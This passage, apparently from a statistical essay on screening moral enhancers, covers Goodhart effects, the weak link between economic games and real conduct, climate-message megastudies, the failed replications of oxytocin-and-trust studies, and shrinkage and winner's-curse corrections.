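The winner among 20 candidates has about a 35% chance of making people morally worse when the trial has 30 people per group, and about a 21% chance even with infinite samples. Both are lower than the 50% chance for a candidate picked at random, but 21% would still be a high risk to accept from a drug that ranked first in a trial with no sampling error.

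Replication corrects only one of the two errors. A second team that repeated the winner's trial with the same game should expect the 0.42 to vanish and the 0.14 to return, with the same mix of moral and non-moral parts. An effect can therefore replicate every time and still be mostly a change in people's willingness to take risks.

Assuming equal spreads probably overstates the candidates' moral effects. Participants play economic games in a quiet room within an hour or two of treatment, and their play is likely to respond more than their conduct over the following months. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so when the noise is unrelated to the goal, the proxy always varies more than the goal. An *r* of 0.4 then implies that moral effects have a spread of only 0.06. The winner's expected moral effect would be about 0.02 with 30 people per group and 0.04 with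 infinitely many.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. As Arbital explains it, anyone who picks the option with the highest proxy score is implicitly looking for options whose proxy score exceeds their true value, even if the proxy is right on average for each option and the person choosing has no wish to exploit its flaws. Yudkowsky was thinking of a powerful AI that searches a vast number of options, but the same effect produces the 0.08 in the first row of the table.

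Garrabrant pointed out that the damage from regressional Goodhart can be quite limited. If the proxy and the goal follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, and only the proxy can be observed, the goal will fall short of what the proxy suggests. Picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high goal, because the expected goal rises in a straight line with the proxy. In the running example, the winner's expected moral effect is 0.06, compared with zero for a random candidate. Regressional Goodhart is therefore a reason to doubt that the winner's effect is as large as its score suggests, but much less of a reason to choose a lower-scoring candidate.

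The argument holds only if the same formula applies to every candidate. In another Arbital example, where it doesn't, five options are worth $10 each and their estimates have a typical error of $2. Five more are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a typical error of $100. The highest estimate comes from the second, worse set about nine times in ten.

Moral enhancers may well differ in this way, because some affect much more of the mind than others. Imagine ten narrow candidates and ten blunt ones, tested in trials so large that chance doesn't affect the results. Moral effects have a spread of 0.06 in both groups. Effects on the proxy alone have a spread of 0.05 for the narrow candidates and 0.25 for the blunt ones, which also change mood, alertness and attitude to risk. The best narrow candidate scores about 0.12, of which 0.07 is moral. The best blunt candidate scores about 0.40, of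 which 0.02 is moral, and a blunt candidate ranks first about 97% of the time. The top scorer is then the wrong choice, even though every effect follows a bell curve and the proxy is positively related to the goal in both groups. Dubljević's complaint that existing drugs are "blunt instruments" is therefore also a reason to distrust rankings that include them.

Very large errors must also be rare, and the relation between proxy and goal must not change at extreme scores. If either condition fails, the top candidates can be misranked even when they are of the same kind, which is a more serious problem than regression.

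### Proxy validity across people and across interventions

The *r* of 0.4 was an assumption. The true value is hard to find, partly because most of the evidence concerns a different correlation. Researchers usually validate an economic game by testing whether people who are generous in the game are also generous elsewhere. Screening depends on whether the *interventions* that raise generosity most in the game also raise it most elsewhere. The first correlation can be strong even when the second is zero, just as taller people tend to be better at basketball but platform shoes don't improve anyone's play.

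Suppose the amount people send in a trust game depends on how much they trust their partner and how well they tolerate risk, and that people differ mainly in trust. The game will then be good at identifying trusting people. Now suppose a laboratory tests ten drugs that affect tolerance for risk but not trust. Some will raise the amount sent more than others, but these differences will have nothing to do with trust, so the game's validity as a measure of trust will be zero across the drugs even though it is high across people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case, in which selecting on a measure produces a larger regressional error because the measure has an additional cause that nobody took into account.

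A game could also predict individuals poorly and still rank interventions well. Whether someone gives to a charity collector on a given afternoon depends on whether she is in a hurry and has any change. These accidents make it hard to predict one person's donation from her play in a game, but they largely cancel out when researchers compare the averages of two large groups. Studies across people mainly help to show whether a game is related to conduct outside the laboratory, which is worth knowing before anyone uses it to screen drugs.

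### Do economic games predict conduct?

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) ran an unusually systematic test at the London School of Economics. Their 363 volunteers came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day they answered 20 questions about how often they had done things like giving money to a stranger. On the second they played seven games for real money, including dictator and trust games. On the third they did an unrelated task and collected £30, always in the same notes and coins so that everybody had change.

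On the way out, each volunteer met one of five staged situations without knowing that it was part of the study. A research assistant asked for help carrying two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes and 70% lent the phone, while between a third and just over half gave money.

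Decisions in the games predicted almost none of this. Of 48 correlations between a decision in a game and behaviour outside, one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or so expected by chance. That correlation, between the amount sent in the trust game and donations to the children's charity, was large (0.54), but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think it was probably spurious. The decisions were also only weakly related to how altruistic people said they had been in the past. Three of the eight were related to the total score for past altruism, and none of those correlations exceeded 0.2. Yet the decisions were often related to one another, with six correlations above 0.4. Players seem to have had a fairly consistent attitude within the games that did not carry over to their behaviour outside the laboratory.

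The count of 48 includes a measure that pools the three requests for money. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published study, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. These results are weaker evidence against the games than they seem, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance about one time in six.

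The figure of 0.14 is the average correlation Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) found in *On the external validity of social preference games* when they combined earlier studies comparing games with field behaviour. About 40% of the correlations in those studies were significant. Even 0.14 may be too high. In the working paper they warned that most studies report one game and one field situation, and that journals prefer positive results. Null results are also hard to publish because a critic can always reply that the abstract game was never meant to match that behaviour. The literature on whether games are valid may therefore be an unplanned screen itself, selecting for positive results.

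Later work is more encouraging. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) recorded people's helpful acts every day for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated only weakly with any single act, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers added more acts together. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), they made a dictator game much better at predicting donations by adding features of the real situation. So the weak results in the LSE study probably came partly from judging each person on one encounter just outside the laboratory, and partly from using games too abstract to resemble real situations.

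Personality traits are also only weakly related to prosocial play. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of six common games and found correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.26.

These studies do not estimate *r*. They compare people without giving them a treatment, so they can't show whether game behavior and conduct change together in response to one. It would be a mistake to use 0.14 as *r* in the formula, but the studies don't support assuming a high *r* for economic games either.

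### Screens that measured attitudes and costly behaviour together

To estimate *r* directly, researchers need to test many interventions and record two outcomes for each, one that is easy to measure and one closer to the goal. No published screen of drugs or brain stimulation appears to have done this. Lai's contest to reduce implicit racial bias came fairly close, and the gains on its test did not reliably carry over to the preferences people reported. The best recent evidence comes from megastudies of messages about climate change. These are only analogues, since they tested short texts, videos and writing exercises rather than enhancers, and donating to an environmental group is only one part of moral improvement. But they compare what people say with what they will pay for, and a screen of moral enhancers that relied on questionnaires would face the same gap between the two.

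Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants complete up to eight tedious pages of number-checking and paid for a real tree for each page completed.

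Every one of the first three measures had a different winner:

| Outcome | Best intervention | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share information | "Doom and gloom" messages | 12.1 percentage points |
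| Trees planted | None | None |

All three winners also reduced tree planting, so a screen that used any of the first three measures as its proxy would have picked an intervention that made people do less.

Vlasceanu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. People who take online surveys have limited patience, and writing a letter leaves them with less of it for checking numbers. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but none of the three winners was among them and some negative effects remained. About half of participants also completed all eight pages, so the task had little room to show improvement. If the time explanation is right, the tree-planting task was itself a flawed proxy, because it partly measured how tired people were.

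A newer study, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and made them more alike in length, at four to five minutes each. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots. This time some interventions did change behaviour that takes money or effort. A text appealing to the purity of America's natural landscape raised real donations the most, with a *d* of 0.18. It also came second on the two composite scores for public and political advocacy, which consist largely of promises and sign-ups, so someone who chose by those scores would have done reasonably well.

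The agreement was only partial. A message about the success of collective action and how good it feels to take part scored highest on public and political advocacy. But the intervention that got the most people to write to their political representative presented protecting the environment as patriotic, and it was not among the best on the composite scores. Goldwert and colleagues also checked whether the letters supported climate action, since a simple count would reward an intervention that provoked angry opponents, and the result held. They tried to find out whether any of the effects lasted two weeks, but only a quarter of the participants came back, too few to tell.

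Voelkel et al. (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, the message that most strengthened belief in climate change, by about 3 points, lowered donations by about 4. The notes also state that the messages' effects on attitudes and intentions were closely correlated, but were unrelated or negatively related to their effects on donations. If the correlation with donations is zero or negative, attitude scores are useless for choosing a message that gets people to give. The evidence for this correlation is limited because it comes from a summary and rests on ten messages. The finding that no message raised donations is firmer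 because it appears in the paper's abstract. Fatigue is also a weaker explanation here than in the tree-planting task, since giving money away takes no time.

The climate studies suggest that proxy validity varies considerably between screens, from below zero to moderately positive. An *r* of 0.4 is therefore not a pessimistic assumption for a screen that relies on what people say. It may be pessimistic for economic games, in which people give up real money, but nobody has the evidence to tell.

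Getting that evidence would be difficult even for a well-funded team, because each intervention supplies only one data point for *r*. If the true value were 0.4 and researchers knew the effects of 20 interventions exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72. Measuring both outcomes in the same people creates another problem. If chance puts several unusually generous people in the treated group, that group will score higher in the game and donate more, and the intervention will seem to have improved both.

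In a screen like the running example, where chance accounts for three quarters of the variance among the estimates, the raw correlation between the two sets of results would be roughly a quarter of *r* plus three quarters of the correlation across people. A game with no validity across interventions, but a correlation of 0.5 with donations across people, would appear to have a validity of about 0.37. Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring the two outcomes in different people, or reduce it by recruiting very large groups. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a registered plan to measure trust and donations together, would add 20 more data points on messages but none on drugs.

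## Oxytocin and trust, 2005 to 2026

Nobody knows how well the trust game screens for moral enhancers. But laboratories have been testing oxytocin with the game for more than twenty years, so researchers can at least check how well the first striking estimate held up.

### The 2005 experiment

Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of either oxytocin or placebo. Fifty minutes later the students played the trust game for real money. Investors could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units. They played four rounds, each with a different anonymous partner, without learning what the partners returned.

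The 29 investors on oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average and the 29 on placebo sent 8.1. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent the maximum, against six of the placebo group. The difference of 1.5 units gives a *d* of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.27.

The paper's p-value of .029 is one-tailed, so it counts only chance results in the predicted direction. Nave and colleagues calculated a p-value of .057 by the usual two-tailed convention, so the result narrowly misses significance. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 2,000 times by the end of 2014.

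Kosfeld and colleagues also ran the risk game with another 61 students, at the same odds as the real trustees had produced. Both groups sent 7.5 units, and the researchers concluded that oxytocin affects trust specifically and not the general willingness to take risks. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The students on oxytocin did send significantly more in the trust game than in the risk game (p = .010), but the students on placebo also sent a little more in the trust game. The conclusion depends on whether oxytocin's effect differs between the games, and that effect was 1.5 units in the trust game and zero in the risk game. Going by the published means and standard deviations, this difference has a standard error of about 1.2 units, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in five.

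### Six follow-ups

Nave and colleagues found six later trials that combined an oxytocin spray with the trust game. None was an exact copy of the original.

In 2008, Baumgartner and co-authors had 49 men play a trust game in a brain scanner after taking oxytocin or a placebo. Over the first six rounds the two groups sent almost the same amount, 7.75 units with oxytocin and 7.64 with placebo. The researchers then told the men, falsely, that half of their partners had betrayed them. The placebo group cut its transfers to 6.47 units, while the oxytocin group sent 8.36. Baumgartner's team concluded from a p-value of .05 that oxytocin blunts people's reaction to betrayal. In 2013, Klackl and co-authors repeated the design on 40 people without the scanner and found no general effect of oxytocin and no difference in the reaction to betrayal.

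Mikolajczak and co-authors (2010) described some partners as reliable, for example people who practised first aid, and others as unreliable. Oxytocin raised transfers to the reliable partners but not to the unreliable ones. It raised transfers most in a risk game against a computer that returned money at random. When Nave and colleagues used the risk game to adjust for each man's attitude to risk, the effect on trust was far from significant, even for reliable partners. People have read this trial as support for the 2005 finding, but it may have picked up the kind of non-moral effect that the risk game is meant to detect.

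In the other three trials, Ebert and co-authors tested 13 healthy people under both treatments and found no difference. Barraza measured slightly lower transfers after oxytocin. Yao and co-authors also measured slightly lower transfers, and their female participants trusted significantly less. The table gives the effect sizes that Nave and colleagues calculated.

| Trial | People | *d* | 95% interval |
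|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005 | 58 | 0.51 | −0.02 to 1.03 |
| Baumgartner, 2008 | 49 | 0.23 | −0.33 to 0.80 |
| Mikolajczak, 2010 | 59 | 0.25 | −0.27 to 0.76 |
| Barraza, 2010 | 66 | −0.21 | −0.73 to 0.30 |
| Klackl, 2013 | 40 | 0.42 | −0.21 to 1.05 |
| Ebert, 2013 | 13 | 0.08 | −0.69 to 0.85 |
| Yao, 2014 | 94 | −0.34 | −0.74 to 0.07 |
| All seven | 379 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |

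(Nave and colleagues put the total at 481 people. The groups they list add up to 379, which also fits the width of the pooled interval.)

The meta-analysis used data chosen to favour oxytocin. It left out games with unreliable partners and patients with borderline personality disorder, because earlier results suggested oxytocin might not increase trust there, and it made no correction for unpublished trials. The pooled effect was still only 0.08, and nearly all of it came from the 2005 trial. Without that trial, the same method gives an average of 0.00 for the other six trials, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.22.

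### Shrinking the 2005 estimate

A careful reader could have anticipated this in 2005 by assuming, as in the running example, that the true effects of candidates average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.15. With a standard error of 0.27, the signal share is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0713), or 0.24. Multiplying the 2005 estimate by this share, the simplest form of shrinkage, gives 0.51 × 0.24, or about 0.12. That is inside both the pooled interval and the interval for the six follow-ups alone, while the raw 0.51 is far outside both.

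So the shrunken estimate would have predicted the later trials much better than the original one. This doesn't confirm the assumed spread of 0.15 in the true effects, though. A spread of 0.05 would shrink the 2005 result to 0.02, and a spread of 0.29 would shrink it to 0.28, the top of the pooled interval. The later trials are compatible with any spread between these two, so they support heavy shrinkage but don't show how heavy it should be.

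There is some biological reason to choose a small spread, because it is doubtful how much of the spray reaches the brain. Mierop, Mikolajczak and Béna (2020), in *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?*, cite an estimate by Leng and Ludwig that at most 0.005% of the dose gets into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Nave and colleagues knew of only one human experiment that had measured a rise there. It had three treated people, and the rise came only after 75 minutes, when most trials have finished their main task.

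The 2005 Zurich trial need not have been flawed. The interval around its estimate runs from just below zero to just above one, so it also contains 0.12. The gap between this trial and the six later ones could also be chance (by my calculation from the table, p is about .08). The mistake was to remember the estimate of 0.51 without the very wide interval around it. None of the six follow-ups had the 60 people per group needed for 80% power to detect 0.51, and detecting 0.12 takes more than 1,000 per group.

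### The sealed envelopes

The largest effect in this literature came from a different test. In a second 2010 study, Mikolajczak and others gave 60 men either oxytocin or a placebo and had them fill in a questionnaire about their sexual practices and fantasies. Each man put his answers in an envelope for the experimenter, who promised not to look. He could leave the envelope open, seal it, or seal it and tape it. In the placebo group, 80% sealed and taped their envelopes, compared with 7% in the oxytocin group. The effect size was *d* = 2.29, more than four times that in the trust game.

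The effect was so strong that the same laboratory planned to use the envelopes as a routine check that the spray had worked. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two new studies. In the first, 95 men rated the experimenter's competence and listed his three greatest flaws before deciding what to do with the envelope. In the second, 61 men answered the original sexual questions. Oxytocin made no significant difference in either, and the estimates were slightly negative (−0.10 and −0.15).

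Chance is a poor explanation for the original result. Lane and colleagues guess that the odds of such a fluke might be one in a billion. They also rule out a true effect of that size, since 14 participants would have been enough to detect it. Inadequate blinding is a more likely explanation. The experimenter in the original study knew who had received oxytocin and may have unintentionally treated the two groups differently, whereas the experimenter in both new studies did not know. The original experimenter also ran the envelope task in the first new study, so a different experimenter cannot by itself explain the change in results. The building and, in one case, the questionnaire had also changed, so the blinding is the probable cause but not proven.

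Lane and colleagues scored each envelope from 1 (sealed and taped) to 3 (open). All four groups in the new studies averaged between 2.06 and 2.19, whereas in the original study the oxytocin group averaged 2.53 and the placebo group 1.23. Most of the original gap therefore came from placebo participants who were far more guarded than any group since. Oxytocin is unlikely to explain this, because those participants never received it.

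Shrinkage would not have caught this error. With 30 people per group, the running example's formula shrinks 2.29 to 0.58, still a sizable estimate for an effect that probably did not exist. The formula corrects for sampling error and assumes that the experiment was otherwise sound. Under the running example's assumptions, though, an estimate of 2.29 would lie more than seven standard deviations from the average, and a result that extreme is a reason to inspect the procedure before shrinking the estimate.

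In 2016 Lane, Luminet, Nave and Mikolajczak reported one laboratory's unpublished results and asked whether the whole field suffered from publication bias. One laboratory's results cannot settle that question, but they show that some trials had gone unpublished, so even a pooled estimate of 0.08 may be too high.

### Looking for the right people and the right conditions

Many researchers instead concluded from the mixed results that oxytocin's effects depend on the person and the situation. Bartz and co-authors argued this in a 2011 review, which found a general effect in only about half of the published studies. They may be right, since many drugs work better for some people than for others. But searching for such conditions is itself a screen, open to the same bias as p-hacking. Nave and colleagues calculate that a team checking five personality traits that make no difference has a 22%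 chance of at least one significant result, and that adding one feature of the situation, such as the partner's reliability, raises this to 40%.

Mierop and colleagues examined 117 articles that tested these conditional effects of oxytocin sprays in healthy adults. Nobody had tried to replicate most of the effects, and the replications that were attempted largely failed. Significant results were no more common in large samples than in small ones, although larger samples should detect real effects more often. They also cite Walum and co-authors' estimate that average statistical power in the field is 16%. At that power, a significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of about two and a half on average.

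Barton, Pruin and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion in their 2025 review, *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition*. They report that studies using the standard dose generally found improvements in trust, empathy and emotion recognition, though some did not. This is not a pooled estimate, however, and a field with low statistical power and unpublished null results can produce many positive reports even when the true effect is small or absent.

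### The 2020 replication

Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, then took part in a much larger test of it. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They suspected that oxytocin may need a little human contact to work, and that the follow-ups had failed because they left this out. In 2005 the students had sat together at tables for five minutes before the game and could chat, although they knew that they would not play against anyone at their own table.

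In pilot sessions where strangers shook hands and introduced themselves, players sent up to 10.9 of their 12 units, which left oxytocin almost no room to increase transfers. When the team made people wait together in silence, the mood was awkward and transfers fell. For the contact condition, the team settled on having men fill in questionnaires at a shared table, where they could talk if they liked. The other men had no contact before the game.

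In the contact condition, where the team expected the effect, men on oxytocin sent about 0.14 units less than men on placebo. Without contact they sent 0.52 units more, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.31. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Declerck and colleagues also found that the data favoured a model in which oxytocin has no effect on transfers over one in which it changes them, by a factor of 10 to 20 depending on the assumptions. Participants could not tell what they had taken. Among those who guessed, 28% in the oxytocin group thought they had received a hormone, against 33% in the placebo group. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a later review, quotes the team's conclusion that the "simple and general hypothesis" that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

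The team then split the men into more and less trusting halves based on a questionnaire. In the less trusting half, oxytocin raised transfers by 1.31 units from a base of 7.04, or about 19% (p = .039), but only without contact. With contact, it lowered them by about 0.7 units. In the more trusting half, oxytocin without contact also lowered transfers slightly.

This was weak evidence on its own. The team had predicted that contact would strengthen the effect, but the effect appeared only without contact. The supplement also reports whether the effect varied with nasal congestion, past nose surgery, discomfort from the spray, autistic traits, sociability, selfishness and attitude to risk. Several of these were sensible checks on whether the spray had worked, but if there were no real effects, nine such analyses would still yield at least one p-value below .05 about 37% of the time, assuming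 they were independent. Declerck and colleagues called the finding exploratory and said that it needed confirmation. *Oxytocin and Trust*, their summary for a wider audience, also reports the puzzling result that the men said they felt more connected in the anonymous condition than in the one with contact.

### Two papers from 2026

Two teams have since followed this up, and at first sight they disagree.

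In *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues (2023) registered a plan for a new replication at Maastricht. They reported the results in 2026. Among 211 people, they found no evidence that oxytocin increased trust or that its effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a range of effects that the researchers have declared too small to matter. The test was inconclusive on their own data, but when they added 321 participants from the 2020 trial, for a total of 532, the whole interval lay within that range.

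*Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, August 2026) tested the hint from 2020 directly. The team, which again included Declerck and Fehr, preregistered its hypothesis and recruited 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire. The men on oxytocin sent about 15% more.

| | Kroll et al. | Vogt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 211, not selected for low trust | 359 men with low trust scores |
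| Before the game | Brief social contact in small groups | Strict anonymity |
| Main result | No evidence of an effect | About 15% more money sent |
| Pooled with earlier data | 532 people, effect too small to pursue | 578 men, 16.9% more money sent |

The designs differ on the two features that mattered in 2020. Kroll's participants met before the game, and in the 2020 data contact removed or even reversed the effect in low-trusting men. If Vogt and colleagues are right, one would therefore expect a null result in Maastricht. The Maastricht trial was also too small to show much about low-trusting people. Kroll et al. told a reviewer in 2023 that they could detect a difference between trusting and distrustful people only if it was large. The less trusting half of the 211 participants would amount to about 50 people per treatment group.

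If the men on placebo sent about 7 units and varied as much as the low-trusting men did in 2020, a 15% increase is roughly one unit, or a *d* of about 0.26. An effect of that size would reach significance in only about a quarter of trials with 50 people per group.

The 15% increase among the 359 new men is a better estimate than the pooled 16.9%, because only the new men provide a real test of the hypothesis. The extra 219 men in the pooled analysis appear to come from the 2020 trial, where the effect first showed up. The University of Zurich news release *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes them as the participants in a comparable earlier study. The researchers formed their hypothesis because low-trusting men in that trial had responded strongly, so that sample was almost certain to support it, and its estimate suffers from the winner's curse. The two percentages imply an increase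 of about 20% among the earlier men. Including them raises the average and makes the result look more certain than it is.

That figure deserves to be taken seriously because the team stated one hypothesis in advance and tested it on new people, in a sample several times larger than any of the early trials. Under the running example's prior, a *d* of 0.26 from 180 people per group shrinks only to about 0.17, because the trial is fairly precise. Few conditional effects in this literature have been retested, and even fewer have replicated. Still, no independent laboratory has repeated the trial, and the finding covers only men. The 2025 working paper was titled *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, and the journal version has "men" instead of "humans".

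Even if oxytocin does make distrustful men send more money to complete strangers, the 2005 result was probably still due to chance. The students in Kosfeld's study had not been selected for low trust, and they had sat and talked with others beforehand. The two large trials that reproduced those conditions found no effect. Very little evidence supports the hormone's reputation for increasing trust in general.

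### Would more trust be a moral gain?

Even if the 15% is real, someone looking for a moral enhancer would have to show that sending more money is an improvement, and some details of the 2005 experiment are discouraging.

Trustees on oxytocin returned no more than trustees on placebo. If the hormone made people generally kinder or fairer, trustees should have returned more, so Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that it does not increase the general inclination to behave prosocially. Investors on oxytocin sent more than investors on placebo but did not expect to get more back, and Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that they minded the prospect of betrayal less.

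Sending more helps investors only if trustees return enough of the money. On average, trustees returned only slightly more than investors had sent. Because the experimenter triples every transfer, sending an extra 1.5 units adds 3 units to the players' combined total, and the trustee kept nearly all of that gain. Investors who raised their transfer to the maximum of 12 earned slightly less on average and ran a greater risk of getting very little back. The two players together were richer, which a utilitarian may welcome, but the investor bore the added risk. The 2005 paper warns that selfish people could use the effect to exploit others.

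A distrustful man might still be better off trusting more if he is unreasonably suspicious and loses friendships and fair deals as a result. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may have produced the 2026 result by strengthening the expectation that others will cooperate, or by reducing the fear of being cheated. The difference matters morally. Correcting an unduly gloomy view of other people looks like an improvement in judgement, but dulling a sometimes justified fear does not, at least without some way of telling when it is justified. Vogt and colleagues did not test the mechanism, and their anonymous game makes the question harder to answer because players who know nothing about their partners cannot judge whom to trust.

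Baumgartner's trial shows how a trust score can mislead. Men given oxytocin kept sending money after hearing that half of their partners had betrayed them. This counts as more trust in the game, but it could equally be called a failure to learn. Although the effect did not replicate, any trial that scores only the amount sent would count such a failure as an improvement.

Mierop and colleagues report that other researchers have linked oxytocin to defensive aggression, ethnocentrism and gloating, which fits the in-group objection in Dubljević and Racine's review. These findings come from the same underpowered literature as the favourable ones, including the 2005 result, and should be discounted just as much.

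If *r* is 0.4 and the spreads are equal, as assumed earlier, the 0.17 left after shrinkage would correspond to an expected moral effect of about 0.07 in distrustful men playing with strangers they never meet. According to the medical reference service epocrates, each man took a single dose and played a single round, so the trial provides no evidence about how he treats anyone he knows.

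## Correcting the estimate and designing a better screen

The easiest remedy for an inflated estimate is a calculation called shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a prior average, the effect one would have expected before seeing the result. It pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. The oxytocin example used the simplest version, with a prior average of zero.

### Shrinkage, step by step

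For the winner of the running screen, which scored 0.56 among 20 candidates with 30 people per group, the full calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a prior, which consists of an average and a spread for the true effects. Here they are 0 and 0.15.
2. Work out the signal share, which is 0.25 for this screen.
3. Multiply the estimate's distance from the prior average by that share, and add the prior average back: 0 + 0.25 × (0.56 − 0) = 0.14.
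4. Work out the remaining uncertainty, which is the prior spread times the square root of one minus the signal share: 0.15 × √0.75 = 0.13.

The winner's true effect on the money sent is therefore probably between about −0.11 and 0.39. The usual 95% interval, which ignores both the prior and the selection, runs from 0.05 to 1.06. After shrinkage, the candidate still has an 86% chance of raising the amount sent, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising it by 0.56 or more.

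If all the trials are the same size, shrinkage multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. A second candidate that scored 0.40 shrinks to 0.10 and remains below the winner's 0.14. The ranking can change when the trials differ in size. In the earlier pair of candidates, a score of 0.3 from 200 people per group shrank to 0.21, while a score of 0.6 from 20 per group shrank to 0.11.

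The order can also change when candidates differ in kind. In the earlier example of narrow and blunt candidates, the best blunt one scored 0.40 and the best narrow one 0.12. A team that knew what share of each group's variation was moral would multiply the first score by 0.05 and the second by 0.59, giving about 0.02 and 0.07, so the narrow candidate would rank higher.

Some fields can take a prior from a large database. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* tests a prior drawn from the Cochrane medical trials that van Zwet, Schwab and Senn analysed. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors and less bias than the usual ones, and their intervals contained the true effect more reliably, both across all trials and among the significant ones. Nobody has a comparable database for moral enhancers.

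A team planning a screen can estimate the prior from the screen's own results, a method called empirical Bayes. Berman and colleagues use the average of all the estimates as the prior mean. For the prior variance, they subtract the variance due to chance error from the variance among the estimates. In the running screen this gives, on average, 0.0892 − 0.0667 = 0.0225, which is the correct variance of the true effects.

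A single screen of 20 small trials can easily miss that average, though. The typical error in the calculated variance is about 0.029, larger than the true variance of 0.0225. In roughly 23% of such screens, the estimates will vary less than expected from chance alone, so the subtraction gives a negative number and the method treats all 20 candidates as equally good. This practically never happens with 300 people per group. Berman and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable with few treatments and underrates a treatment that really is far better than the rest. The method is also unsuitable for an unplanned screen, because missing trials distort both the average and the variance.

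### What if the prior is wrong?

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) object in *Inference on Winners* that empirical Bayes removes the winner's curse only if the assumed bell curve matches the real distribution of effects. In a 2021 draft, they tested this on American neighbourhoods, which officials may want to rank by how well poor children from each one do as adults. They simulated choosing the top third of neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest metropolitan areas, treating the published estimates as the truth and adding chance error. The 95% intervals from empirical Bayes contained the true value over 90% of the time in some areas and less than 1% of the time in others.

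In the same simulations, however, the empirical Bayes estimates usually had the smallest typical error of any method. So a poor prior may still give a good estimate, but with an interval that is much too narrow.

Using the raw estimate isn't a way to avoid assumptions either. It amounts to a prior on which an effect of 5 standard deviations is as likely as an effect of 0.1, and nobody believes that about a nasal spray. One can check how wrong the prior of 0.15 would have to be before the raw estimate did better:

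| Actual spread of true effects | Winner's estimate | Estimate shrunk with a prior of 0.15 | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Even in the last row, where the prior understates the spread by half, the shrunken estimate is closer to the truth on average. The raw estimate is closer only if the actual spread is above about 0.33, which would mean that roughly a third of all candidates have an effect of at least 0.33 in either direction. Nothing in the literature on moral enhancers suggests that effects this large are so common.

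The objection is stronger for a single exceptional candidate. If a drug really had an effect of 0.8, and a trial with 30 people per group measured it correctly, shrinkage would reduce the estimate to 0.20. Someone who abandoned the drug because of that estimate would lose the best candidate so far. The shrunken estimate is a reasonable forecast, but an unusual score is also a reason to test again.

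### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews and colleagues offer a different correction, which uses only the fact that the winner won. Suppose the runner-up in our example screen scored 0.42. The winner must have scored higher than that, so its score follows a bell curve with everything below 0.42 cut off. Andrews and colleagues estimate the true effect as the value that would make the observed 0.56 the median of this truncated curve, which here is 0.31. The method is "median-unbiased", meaning that it overestimates as often as it underestimates, whatever the true effects are.

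The correction depends on the gap between first and second place. If the runner-up had scored 0.20, the corrected estimate would be 0.53, because a winner that far ahead would probably have won without luck. If the runner-up had scored 0.54, the corrected estimate would be about −1.7. A candidate whose true effect is far below the runner-up's score usually wins narrowly when it wins at all, so a narrow win is consistent with a very low true effect, and the method has no prior to rule out an implausibly harmful spray.

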